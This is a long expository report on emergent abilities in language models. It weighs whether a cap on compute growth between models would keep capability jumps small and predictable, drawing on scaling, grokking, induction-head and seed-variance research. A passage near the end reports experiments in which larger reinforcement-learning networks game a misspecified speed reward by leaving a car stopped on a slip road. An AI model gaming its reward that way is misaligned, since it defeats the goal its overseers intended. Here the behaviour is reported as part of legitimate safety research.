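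Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They classed 67 as emergent, 58 as smoothly improving and 45 as flat, meaning no model yet beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent, and arithmetic tasks were emergent less often than they had expected. The sorting involved judgement. For instance, they counted the chemical-elements task as smooth, but the survey by Berti and colleagues lists it as a breakthrough.

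### How far apart the models were

These jumps look sudden partly because developers had trained so few models. Wei and colleagues list the training compute of every model they discuss, so we can calculate how much compute separated the last model that failed from the first that succeeded. The last two columns below show how many more models a developer would have had to train between those two under a compute cap of k = 2 or k = 4.

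| Models and task | Change in score | Ratio of compute | Models in between, k = 2 | Models in between, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, three-digit addition | under 1% to 8% | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| LaMDA, short sums | near 0 to well above | 5.2 | 2 | 1 |
| PaLM, Word in Context | chance to above chance | 8.7 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-3, three-digit addition | 8% to 80% | 13.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gopher, MMLU | about 25% to 60% | 43 | 5 | 2 |
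| Chinchilla, MMLU | about 25% to well above | 66 | 6 | 3 |

Most of these ratios are far larger than any step a cap would allow. DeepMind's Gopher family had no model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, so the chart doesn't show whether its MMLU score rose evenly over that range or all at once. Only the smallest jump in the table, GPT-3's rise from under 1% to 8%, fits within a single twofold step.

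Ganguli and colleagues give another example that seems to fit. The share of programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when a Google model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. But doubling the parameters doubles compute only if the amount of training text stays the same. Google's LaMDA models of nearly the same two sizes differed 4.6-fold in compute because the larger one also trained on more text. The early evidence therefore shows that scores can rise a lot when compute grows tenfold or fiftyfold, but it shows very little about twofold or fourfold increases.

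In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepts that the curves might look smooth if someone trained models at many more sizes. He thinks this misses the point, because if performance is flat up to some threshold and rises after it, extrapolating from the flat part will not predict the rise, however smooth it is. He contrasts GPT-4's loss, which OpenAI predicted from far smaller models, with abilities that nobody could predict even from a model trained with half the compute.

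This reply is fair about whether people can foresee the next step, but less persuasive about whether that step is limited in size. A compute cap would produce the intermediate models that were missing in 2022. If ability rises gradually, one of those models would show part of an ability before a later one had all of it.

A more serious problem for a cap is that the amount of compute at which an ability appears varies between models. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models were close to guessing, while the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance. That version used slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as the largest LaMDA, so every cap would permit Google's step from LaMDA to PaLM. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training text and differences in design may explain the improvement.

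### How scoring can turn a steady gain into a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford proposed a different explanation for the jumps. They argued that a model's chance of producing each correct token rises smoothly with scale, and that harsh scoring rules make this rise look like a leap.

Their argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting a token right is e raised to minus the loss, so p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the score is exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

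chance of a fully correct answer ≈ p^L

Raising p to a high power keeps the result close to zero until p is nearly 1. For an answer of 50 tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of 50 | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 92% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 94% | 3 | 4.5% |
| 96% | 2 | 13% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% |

Each row has one fewer wrong token than the row before, so a score that counted wrong tokens would improve in a straight line. Exact match rises by one percentage point between the first two rows and by 23 between the last two, so someone who saw only the right-hand column would say the ability had emerged.

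Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option more probability than any other, and 0 otherwise. A model could raise the probability of the correct option from 10% to 30% and get no credit because a wrong option still had 35%. A further rise of a few points would change the score from 0 to 1.

Small test sets make the effect worse. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 61% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. Its developers would then record a score of zero and conclude that it lacked the ability altogether. Schaeffer and colleagues also blame the scarcity of large models, which leaves few points on the upper part of the curve.

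The independence assumption is false, as they acknowledge. A model that makes one mistake in a sum may be more likely to make another. They use the formula because its curves resemble the published ones, and then test the idea in three ways.

### The tests of the scoring argument

The first test used GPT-3's arithmetic, because OpenAI let outsiders query the models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked four versions to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved steadily with size. When they generated many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact match, and accuracy fell with the length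 of the answer, roughly in line with p^L.

This is strong evidence about arithmetic because only the scoring changed. But it has the same weakness as the original reports. The four models were about 4 to 26 times apart in compute, so a smooth-looking line through four points cannot rule out an abrupt change between two of them.

For the second test, they surveyed published BIG-bench results using a score from the benchmark's creators. The score divides the full range of a model family's results by the typical change from one size to the next, and it is negative if the best result comes before the worst. A family with results of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% would score 4, while one with results of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 40% would score 40. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics produced any high scores. In Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of the cases appeared under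 two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

That figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-bench tasks used one of those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that the benchmark often scores a task with several metrics, and jumps did not appear under the others. They also took tasks where LaMDA had seemed to jump and rescored it with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. They add that with more than 200 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some apparent jumps would appear by chance.

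In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where none had been reported. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right.

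The image experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump without any sudden change in the model. The experiments can't show that scoring created all the jumps in language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim this. They write that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly, and that they could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, the models that produced several of the original examples.

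Wei and colleagues, whose paper Schaeffer and colleagues criticise, had already found that loss on six emergent BIG-bench tasks improved even among models whose scores were still near chance. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because scores on three tasks with written answers still jumped under metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that these metrics are as lenient as they seem. One of them, BLEU, counts short runs of words that an answer shares with a reference text, and it gives zero if no run of four words matches. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, small changes in the error rate on each token also produced sharp changes in BLEU.

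### Whether partial credit is the right measure

Jason Wei replied that people want exactly the right answer on many tasks. If the question is 15 + 23, they want 38. He argued that although 37 is closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and of little use for testing whether the model can add. Miranda answered a similar point in AIhub's 2024 interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* He said schools give partial credit to a pupil who forgets to carry a one because nobody concludes from one slip that the pupil can't do mathematics.

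Complete success, or exact match, is usually the better measure of whether a model can already do harm, since a program with one fatal error doesn't run. Partial success rises earlier, so it is more useful for judging how close the next model will be to doing harm. But exact match can be too strict even for judging present harm. An expert who can find and repair the last two mistakes in a model's answer gets most of the benefit of a correct one, so the danger may arrive earlier and more gradually than exact-match scores suggest.

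Wei's stronger objection is that a smooth metric helps with forecasting only if it predicts the score people care about, and he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. His own team had measured loss on the emergent tasks but could not use it to predict when the jump would come. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in this sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

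Schaeffer and colleagues also had the benefit of hindsight, because they chose edit distance for tasks they already knew had jumped. A developer about to train a new model doesn't know which tasks will jump next, and would have to choose a suitable smooth measure in advance for every ability that matters. This is easy for addition, where each digit is either right or wrong, but much harder for a task like planning a cyberattack, where there is no agreed way to judge that a failed plan was 60% correct.

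Some jumps also remain under a different metric. Wei points to a large kink in the loss itself on a BIG-bench task that involves converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta that the literature still shows discontinuities with continuous metrics and with single-step predictions, where the p^L effect does not arise.

### A threshold in the loss

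Du, Zeng and colleagues in China presented the most direct experimental challenge to the scoring argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks and plotted the results against pretraining loss instead of size or compute.

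Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. When Du and colleagues plotted the same results against compute, for most tasks models of different sizes no longer fell on one curve. Loss therefore predicts ability better than compute does, at least among models with the same design and training corpus.

On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese. The threshold was the same for all four, even though they differ in language and answer format. Du and colleagues suspect the four share a threshold because they are harder than the other eight.

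Du and colleagues rescored the two multiple-choice exams with continuous metrics to test whether scoring caused the threshold. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement isn't real progress on the task. On a four-option exam, a model that knows nothing averages 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on option A, and 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. On this view, a smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that a model has become less confident in its guesses, and knowledge of the subject begins to count only below 0.75.

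They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results and calculate that only the largest model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks where the Stanford team had made the jump disappear with the Brier score. The calculation relies on a guess about how the Stanford team scaled its scores, so it is suggestive at most. Still, they are right that a metric can be smooth because it measures something other than the ability in question.

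Du and colleagues used continuous metrics only for the two multiple-choice exams, so the p^L explanation could still account for the results on the word problems, which they scored by exact match. MMLU's format might also produce a threshold by itself, because a model must learn to answer with a single letter before its knowledge can affect the score. The figure of 2.2 depends on their text and tokenizer, so nobody can use it to predict when another company's model will cross a threshold.

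For a compute cap, how performance rises above the threshold matters as much as where the threshold lies. Du and colleagues followed three of their models through 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of training and tested them about every 43 billion tokens, which is much finer than the spacing between models in 2022. Once the loss fell below 2.2, performance climbed gradually rather than jumping. The results support Wei on foreseeability, because the flat part of the curve does not show where the climb will begin. They are fairly reassuring about the size of the jumps, because a developer that took small enough steps in loss would have seen weak versions of the ability first. Small steps in compute would not guarantee this, since better methods can lower the loss without extra compute.

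### Chance differences between training runs

More recent work suggests that each side of the dispute was partly right. Almost all the charts in the debate show one model at each size. A random number called a seed determines a model's starting parameter values and the order of its training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers from hundreds of seeds at each size to measure how much the results varied.

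In one task, models trained on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked for longer numbers, while others of the same size, trained on the same data, mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. Someone who trained one model at each size would see either a smooth curve or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the random seeds.

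Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the hardest token in the answer, so harsh scoring did not create the clusters. They also found that no model succeeded below a minimum size and that successful models appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, though most runs did not succeed until the networks were considerably larger.

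To test a real language model, researchers took Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reset part of its final layers to random values 80 times, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, copies of the version with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned the multiple-choice format, while the other scored at least as well as guessing. Every copy of the version with 1.5 billion parameters scored at least as well as guessing. The split appeared in the loss as well as in accuracy.

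Their results might also explain one of Jason Wei's favourite examples, in which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. On one artificial task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of size only because the chance of success went down, while the average among successful models kept rising.

If large models behave in the same way, a compute cap could limit the average improvement from one model to the next without limiting the improvement between two actual models. Neither side of the original debate considered this problem. Suppose that 20% of training runs at one size acquire an ability, and 40% do with twice the compute. The average improvement is modest, but a developer trains only one model at each size, and there is a 32% chance (0.8 × 0.4) that the first lacks the ability and the second has it. Even if the developer repeated the first run with no extra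 compute, the chance would be 16% (0.8 × 0.2).

It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier models. The models tested were tiny, and resetting part of a trained model is only a substitute for training many large ones from scratch, which would be far too expensive. A large developer's training text also covers most skills many times, so failure by bad luck may be rare. But the newest and hardest abilities are the ones that only some runs might acquire, and safety testers worry about those most. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms that the effect occurs in ordinary pretraining. Across ten training runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, it finds that some abilities appear suddenly and at random moments, when a model learns particular internal patterns.

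Reviews of the field attribute some reported jumps, but not all, to the choice of metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites sharp transitions that researchers have observed in continuous metrics and in the loss on individual examples. Berti and colleagues largely agree. They would rather ask whether a new internal mechanism accompanies an ability, and note that researchers have not yet checked this for most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

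Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "emergence". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that in the study of complex systems, emergence doesn't require a sudden change. It means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description now predicts its behaviour, as the laws of fluids do for large numbers of molecules. They may well be right about the term, but a compute cap depends on how large and how predictable the changes are.

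### How a small gain can complete a long task

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the jump on a given task is only a smooth improvement scored by exact match, their formula can be used to calculate how large a jump one compute step could produce. If the step multiplies the loss on the answer's tokens by a factor r, the chance of complete success rises from s to s^r. Halving the loss, for example, raises the chance of success to its square root, which means from 1% to 10%, from 25% to 50%, or from 81% to 90%. The gain from halving the loss is never more than 25 percentage points, regardless of the answer's length.

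GPT-3's addition scores fit the formula surprisingly well. Krakauer and colleagues give the six-billion-parameter model's score as 1%. The rises from 1% to 8% and from 8% to 80% then both imply that the loss on the answers fell by about 47% with each doubling of compute. On this curve, a developer that doubled compute each time would have seen scores of roughly 8%, 27%, 50% and 69% on the way to 80%. A doubling could have added at most about 23 points, and a fourfold increase at most about 44. The curve is interpolated from only three results, and nobody trained the models in between. Still, it suggests that a cap of k = 2 would have turned the best-known jump in the literature into a series of visible steps.

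But r differs from task to task, and a compute cap doesn't limit it. Under the Chinchilla law, a fourfold increase in compute lowers a model's overall loss by only about 2%. By the estimate above, the same increase lowered GPT-3's loss on three-digit sums by about 72%. Nobody could have calculated the second figure from the rate at which overall loss was falling alone. Better methods or more relevant training text can also reduce the loss on a particular task without any increase in compute.

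Long tasks are a further problem, because a gain that looks trivial on short tests can be decisive for them. Consider a task with 1,000 steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes the task about 0.7% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works out how the length of task a model can finish depends on its accuracy at each step. If H is the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success, then

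H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Each time the error rate halves, the length of task a model can complete doubles, even when accuracy on short tests seems to have levelled off.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that accuracy stays constant throughout the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that real models' accuracy changes over long tasks, and notes that they may also correct their own mistakes. A model whose accuracy falls during a task will finish fewer long tasks than the formula predicts. A model that corrects its errors will finish more, and getting better at correcting them could let it complete considerably longer tasks without much change in its accuracy on single steps.

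An evaluator could easily fail to see such a change coming. In the 1,000-step example, the weaker model would have about an even chance of failing the whole task 100 times in a row. On a test of single steps, it would already be right 99.5% of the time and appear to have little room to improve. The next model would score 0.4 percentage points higher on that test and complete more than a third of the long tasks.

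## Abrupt learning inside neural networks

Strict scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump, but some jumps also appear in continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer. In those cases, the network may have changed suddenly. Researchers look for such changes during a single training run and between finished models of different sizes. A compute cap concerns only finished models. If every model acquires a skill suddenly in the first week of training, the old and new models both end up with it, so there is no jump between them for the cap to limit. The sudden change matters if the old model's training ended just before it and the new model's continued past it, or if the skill appears only in networks above a certain size.

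### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 Transformers through training and documented the best-known sudden change in language models (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). A Transformer processes text in layers, each with several attention heads. For each token, a head weights every earlier token and carries information forward from the ones with the most weight.

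An induction head continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the current token is "Mrs". A head in an earlier layer has already added to each token some information about the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, matches the current "Mrs" to that position and raises the probability of "Dursley". This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases. But on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once they had induction heads, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

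Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, meaning how much earlier text improves a model's predictions, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. Induction heads formed over the same period. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which normally keeps flattening but here briefly steepened. Most new skills, such as arithmetic, would affect the overall loss far too little to be visible on that curve. These measurements all use average loss, so exact-match scoring can't have created the jump.

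In small models, the evidence that induction heads caused the improvement is strong. Removing them eliminated most of the in-context learning. One-layer models, which normally can't form them, showed no such improvement until the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough. For the largest models, the evidence is only correlational and comes from about 15 snapshots per training run.

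This jump would hardly matter for a compute cap. Every model with more than one layer, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, made the jump in roughly the same window of training tokens and had about the same score afterward. By the 6 × N × D rule, the smallest of these models entered the window at about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest at about 2 × 10²⁰, so no single amount of compute marks the change. If the window is the same for larger models, Chinchilla passed through it in the first 0.4% of its run. But the window spans a doubling of training tokens, and therefore of compute. A developer that stopped one model at 2.5 billion tokens and the next at 5 billion would have seen the entire jump in one step under a cap of k = 2.

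Later work helps explain why such changes are sudden. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small Transformers to label an item using labelled examples in the same input. The networks first learned to pick at random between the two labels in the examples, and then their loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed. In the theory in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), the copying part of the circuit appears discontinuously as the amount of training data grows, but only with standard attention; the change is more gradual with a simpler, linear form. The suddenness therefore depends partly on the network's design.

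*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* adds a causal experiment on Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI with many saved checkpoints from each run. The researchers found the first checkpoint at which a model could do a task, such as continuing a repeated sequence, and took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from it. They then imposed these patterns on the previous checkpoint, which couldn't do the task. The earlier checkpoint's probability for the right answer rose most of the way to the later one's, so it had already learned almost everything it needed for the task except where to attend.

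Most of these checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in runs of 143,000 steps, and the probability of the right answer jumped between one checkpoint and the next. For a skill that appears at step 50,000, the gap between checkpoints is a 2% increase in the compute spent on the run so far.

### Grokking and the progress beneath it

A sudden change in what a network can do may follow a long period of gradual change inside it. The clearest example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to succeed on new ones.

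In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

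They then worked out how the finished network does the sums. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. To score a possible answer c to the sum a + b, it computes roughly

score(c) = a weighted sum of cos(w × (a + b − c)) over five values of w

where each w is a whole-number multiple of 2π/113. If c is right, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so all five cosines equal 1 and the score is at its highest. For a wrong answer the cosines largely cancel out.

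Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the training run and measure how far the method had developed. They deleted everything in the network's output except the five waves and measured the loss that remained. They also did the reverse, deleting only the five waves and measuring how much the network's performance suffered on sums it had already memorised. These measurements divide the run into three periods:

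- Until about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training sums and made no use of the five waves.
- From pass 1,400 to 9,400, it came to rely on them more and more, even for sums it had memorised. Its loss on unseen sums stayed high.
- From pass 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded, and the loss on unseen sums suddenly fell. Weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the parameters, removed the memorised answers because the general method could do the same work with smaller parameters.

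A tester who looked only at answers would have seen no progress on unseen sums for 8,000 passes, although the network was steadily building the method that would solve them. The measurements that revealed this progress offer hope of foreseeing abrupt jumps, but Nanda and colleagues could define them only after taking the finished network apart, and even then could not have predicted when the change would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism and apply them to earlier checkpoints. They cannot do this for a dangerous ability that no model has yet acquired, because there is no completed mechanism to study.

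Grokking may also be rare in ordinary language models, which see most of their training text about once. In the clock experiments, a network with enough training data no longer memorised first, but its losses on seen and unseen sums still fell sharply, at the same time. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes networks that reached about 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of sums but stayed at 0% on a held-out kind, however long they were trained. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) does report a form of grokking in mixture-of-experts models pretrained on a broad body of text, but the models grokked different groups of text at different times. If that is typical, the average loss could fall smoothly while many separate sudden changes took place.

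### How many sudden gains can produce a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They suppose that predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a given skill or lacks it. Some skills help with far more tokens than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. If the k-th most useful skill is the one that matters for a share p(k) of all tokens, the model assumes a power law:

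p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Let b be the loss on a token when the model lacks the skill it calls for, and a the loss when the model has it. After the network has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1))

This curve is smooth and has the same general shape as a scaling law, even though each skill is learned all at once. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, doubling the parameters doubles n.

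This example uses α = 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia models, and two invented token losses, 5 without the relevant skill and 1 with it.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall from previous model | Loss on tokens that need skill 1,500 | Loss on tokens that need skill 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.15 | – | 5 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 3.03 | 0.12 | 1 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 2.92 | 0.11 | 1 | 5 |
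| 8,000 | 2.81 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |

The average loss falls by a little less with each doubling, as expected from a scaling law. Skill 1,500 goes from absent to complete in a single step, but learning it lowers the average loss by only about 0.0001, because only about one token in 35,000 requires it. The step can also be much smaller than a doubling. Going from 1,499 skills to 1,500 takes less than 0.1% more parameters, so a cap of k = 1.001 would still allow a model to gain the whole skill at once.

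Better training data could let models learn a skill earlier without extra compute. If a developer added text that made skill 6,000 appear ten times as often, the skill would move up to about place 700 in the order, and the smallest model in the table would learn it.

In this model, an ability appears suddenly if it depends on one skill, or on several close together in the order. An ability that draws on hundreds of skills spread along the order improves gradually.

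Michaud and colleagues first checked that networks could behave this way. They built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

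The results were less clear in real language models. Across Pythia models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues admit that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be chance, since they had only one run at each size. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of parameters well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. Still, the theory shows that a smooth loss curve is not evidence that individual skills improve smoothly.

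*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, November 2025) reported another change that the loss curve did not show. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. At a distinct point early in training, its output changed from random fragments to recognisable words. Several statistics shifted together, including average word length and the number of correctly spelled words. Hong and Hong take this to mean that phase transitions (sudden reorganisations, like water freezing) are a general feature of how language models learn.

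That is a lot to conclude from one tiny model. The scoring problem also still partly affects their statistics, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right.

### Differences between runs of the same size

Zhao and colleagues found that runs of the same size can split into successes and failures, which makes their average score hard to interpret. An average accuracy of 70% could come from ten models that each score 70%, or from seven that score 100% and three that score 0%.

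They found something close to both cases in a test of English grammar. Small networks learned to turn statements into questions, using training examples that fitted two different rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. The other moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which would turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Can the dog that swim will bark?" On test sentences that showed which rule each network had learned, most three-layer networks scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%.

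Averaging over many seeds can hide a jump, because the average rises gradually as more runs succeed, even though no individual run is halfway to success.

Reusing the same random seed for every model can't remove the effect of chance, because the starting values the seed produces for a larger network have no meaningful relation to those for a smaller one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites experiments in which changing just one starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as choosing all the starting values afresh.

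The partly reset copies of Qwen2.5 suggest a problem with limiting loss instead of compute. Their overall training losses formed a single smooth cluster, but their losses on MMLU questions split. Copies with similar overall losses could therefore differ in whether they could handle MMLU questions at all.

The share of MMLU questions in the training text also made a large difference to whether the smaller model learned the answer format. Most copies failed to learn it when the share was 5%, and all of them learned it when the share was above 20%. Zhao and colleagues compare the effect of raising this share, with model size fixed, to that of making the model larger.

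### Jumps between model sizes

Sudden learning during training can produce a jump in capability between finished models. In the Pythia experiments described above, larger models acquired skills earlier on average. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten runs at each size learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Suppose a small model needs 150,000 steps to learn a skill and a slightly larger one needs 140,000. If training stops at 143,000 steps, only the larger model has the skill, and the difference looks like an effect of size.

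Performance also changed suddenly with network size in a setting without exact-match scoring. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train small networks in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They gave the networks nine slightly wrong goals and measured how well the networks met the intended ones. In five cases, more capable networks did worse by the intended goal, and in four of those the decline came suddenly as the networks grew.

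In one traffic simulation, the networks were meant to shorten the average commute but earned reward for a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger ones left their car stopped on the slip road, which kept the other traffic moving fast. Speed and commuting time are continuous measures, so the jump between smaller and larger networks came from a change in behaviour.

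This is one of the few results that bear directly on small compute steps. Nanda and colleagues point out that, in these experiments, as little as 30% more parameters could cause this kind of cheating. With the same amount of training, that is about a 30% increase in compute, well within a cap of k = 2. The networks were tiny and specialised, though, and they changed how they pursued a reward rather than gaining a new ability.

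For larger language models, there is little evidence of jumps between sizes. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) mentions that Pythia's developers reported a transition near 3 billion parameters, where models began to acquire complex factual and structural abilities that smaller ones failed to learn from the same text. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compares models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and finds that the larger one has a much simpler internal representation of legal reasoning, a change it likens to a phase transition. But a comparison of only two sizes, nearly nine times apart, can't show whether the change was abrupt or gradual.

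### What carries over to frontier models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than today's leading ones. The experiments with ten seeds cover only elementary skills in models of up to 410 million parameters, and the observations of induction heads stop at 13 billion. Larger models also learn simple skills earlier and more reliably, so the small experiments are only an analogy for the harder skills that matter at the frontier.

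*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) studied harder skills in somewhat larger models, and its results suggest that the analogy partly holds. On a task that was hard for the Pythia models it tested, the 410-million-parameter model reached 28% after 100,000 steps and then fell back to 4%, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model acquired the ability. The larger model's internal representations changed about 49,000 steps before its behaviour did, which is a third of the training run. But the same kind of change begins within the first few hundred steps on easy benchmarks too, so it is of little use for predicting when, or whether, a particular ability will follow.

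Experiments with many seeds or closely spaced sizes are too expensive for frontier models, so it is an open question how discrete their skills are. If the quantization model is even roughly right, a compute cap limits how many new skills arrive together, but each skill still arrives complete. In the worked example, doubling the parameters in one step brings 1,000 new skills. Doubling them in four steps of about 19% would bring between 190 and 320 new skills per step. This would help testers by giving them fewer new skills to look for in each model, but they would not see a weaker version of any skill first.

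A broad ability that draws on hundreds of skills, such as general competence at programming, could still improve smoothly under a cap, and its average score would be a fair guide to the size of each step. A cap offers much less protection when a model already has nearly every skill a dangerous task requires, because an arbitrarily small step could supply the last one. Until then, testers might see only failures on the complete task, but testing its parts as well would show them how few skills were missing.

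## How well the next model's abilities can be forecast

A sudden gain in ability does less harm if the developer expected it. So a compute cap that fails to keep each gain small could still be useful if it kept each one predictable. How far ahead people can forecast varies a lot between tasks. Researchers can often predict an average score on a familiar test to within a few points, even for models with many times more compute than the ones they studied. They are much worse at predicting when a model will first succeed at something no earlier model could do.

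### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual method has two stages, because loss follows compute more regularly than accuracy does. First, the forecaster trains several small models and measures their loss on the task's correct answers rather than on text in general. If the question is "Which gas do plants absorb?", this is the loss on "carbon dioxide". A curve like the Chinchilla law, fitted to these losses, gives the loss to expect from a larger model. The forecaster then fits a second curve that converts this loss into accuracy. A common choice is

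accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(m × (L − L₀)))

L is the loss on the answers, b is the score from guessing, and a is the difference between b and the highest possible score. L₀ is the loss at which a model scores halfway between b and the highest possible score, and m sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped, flat near the guessing score, steep in the middle and flat again near the top.

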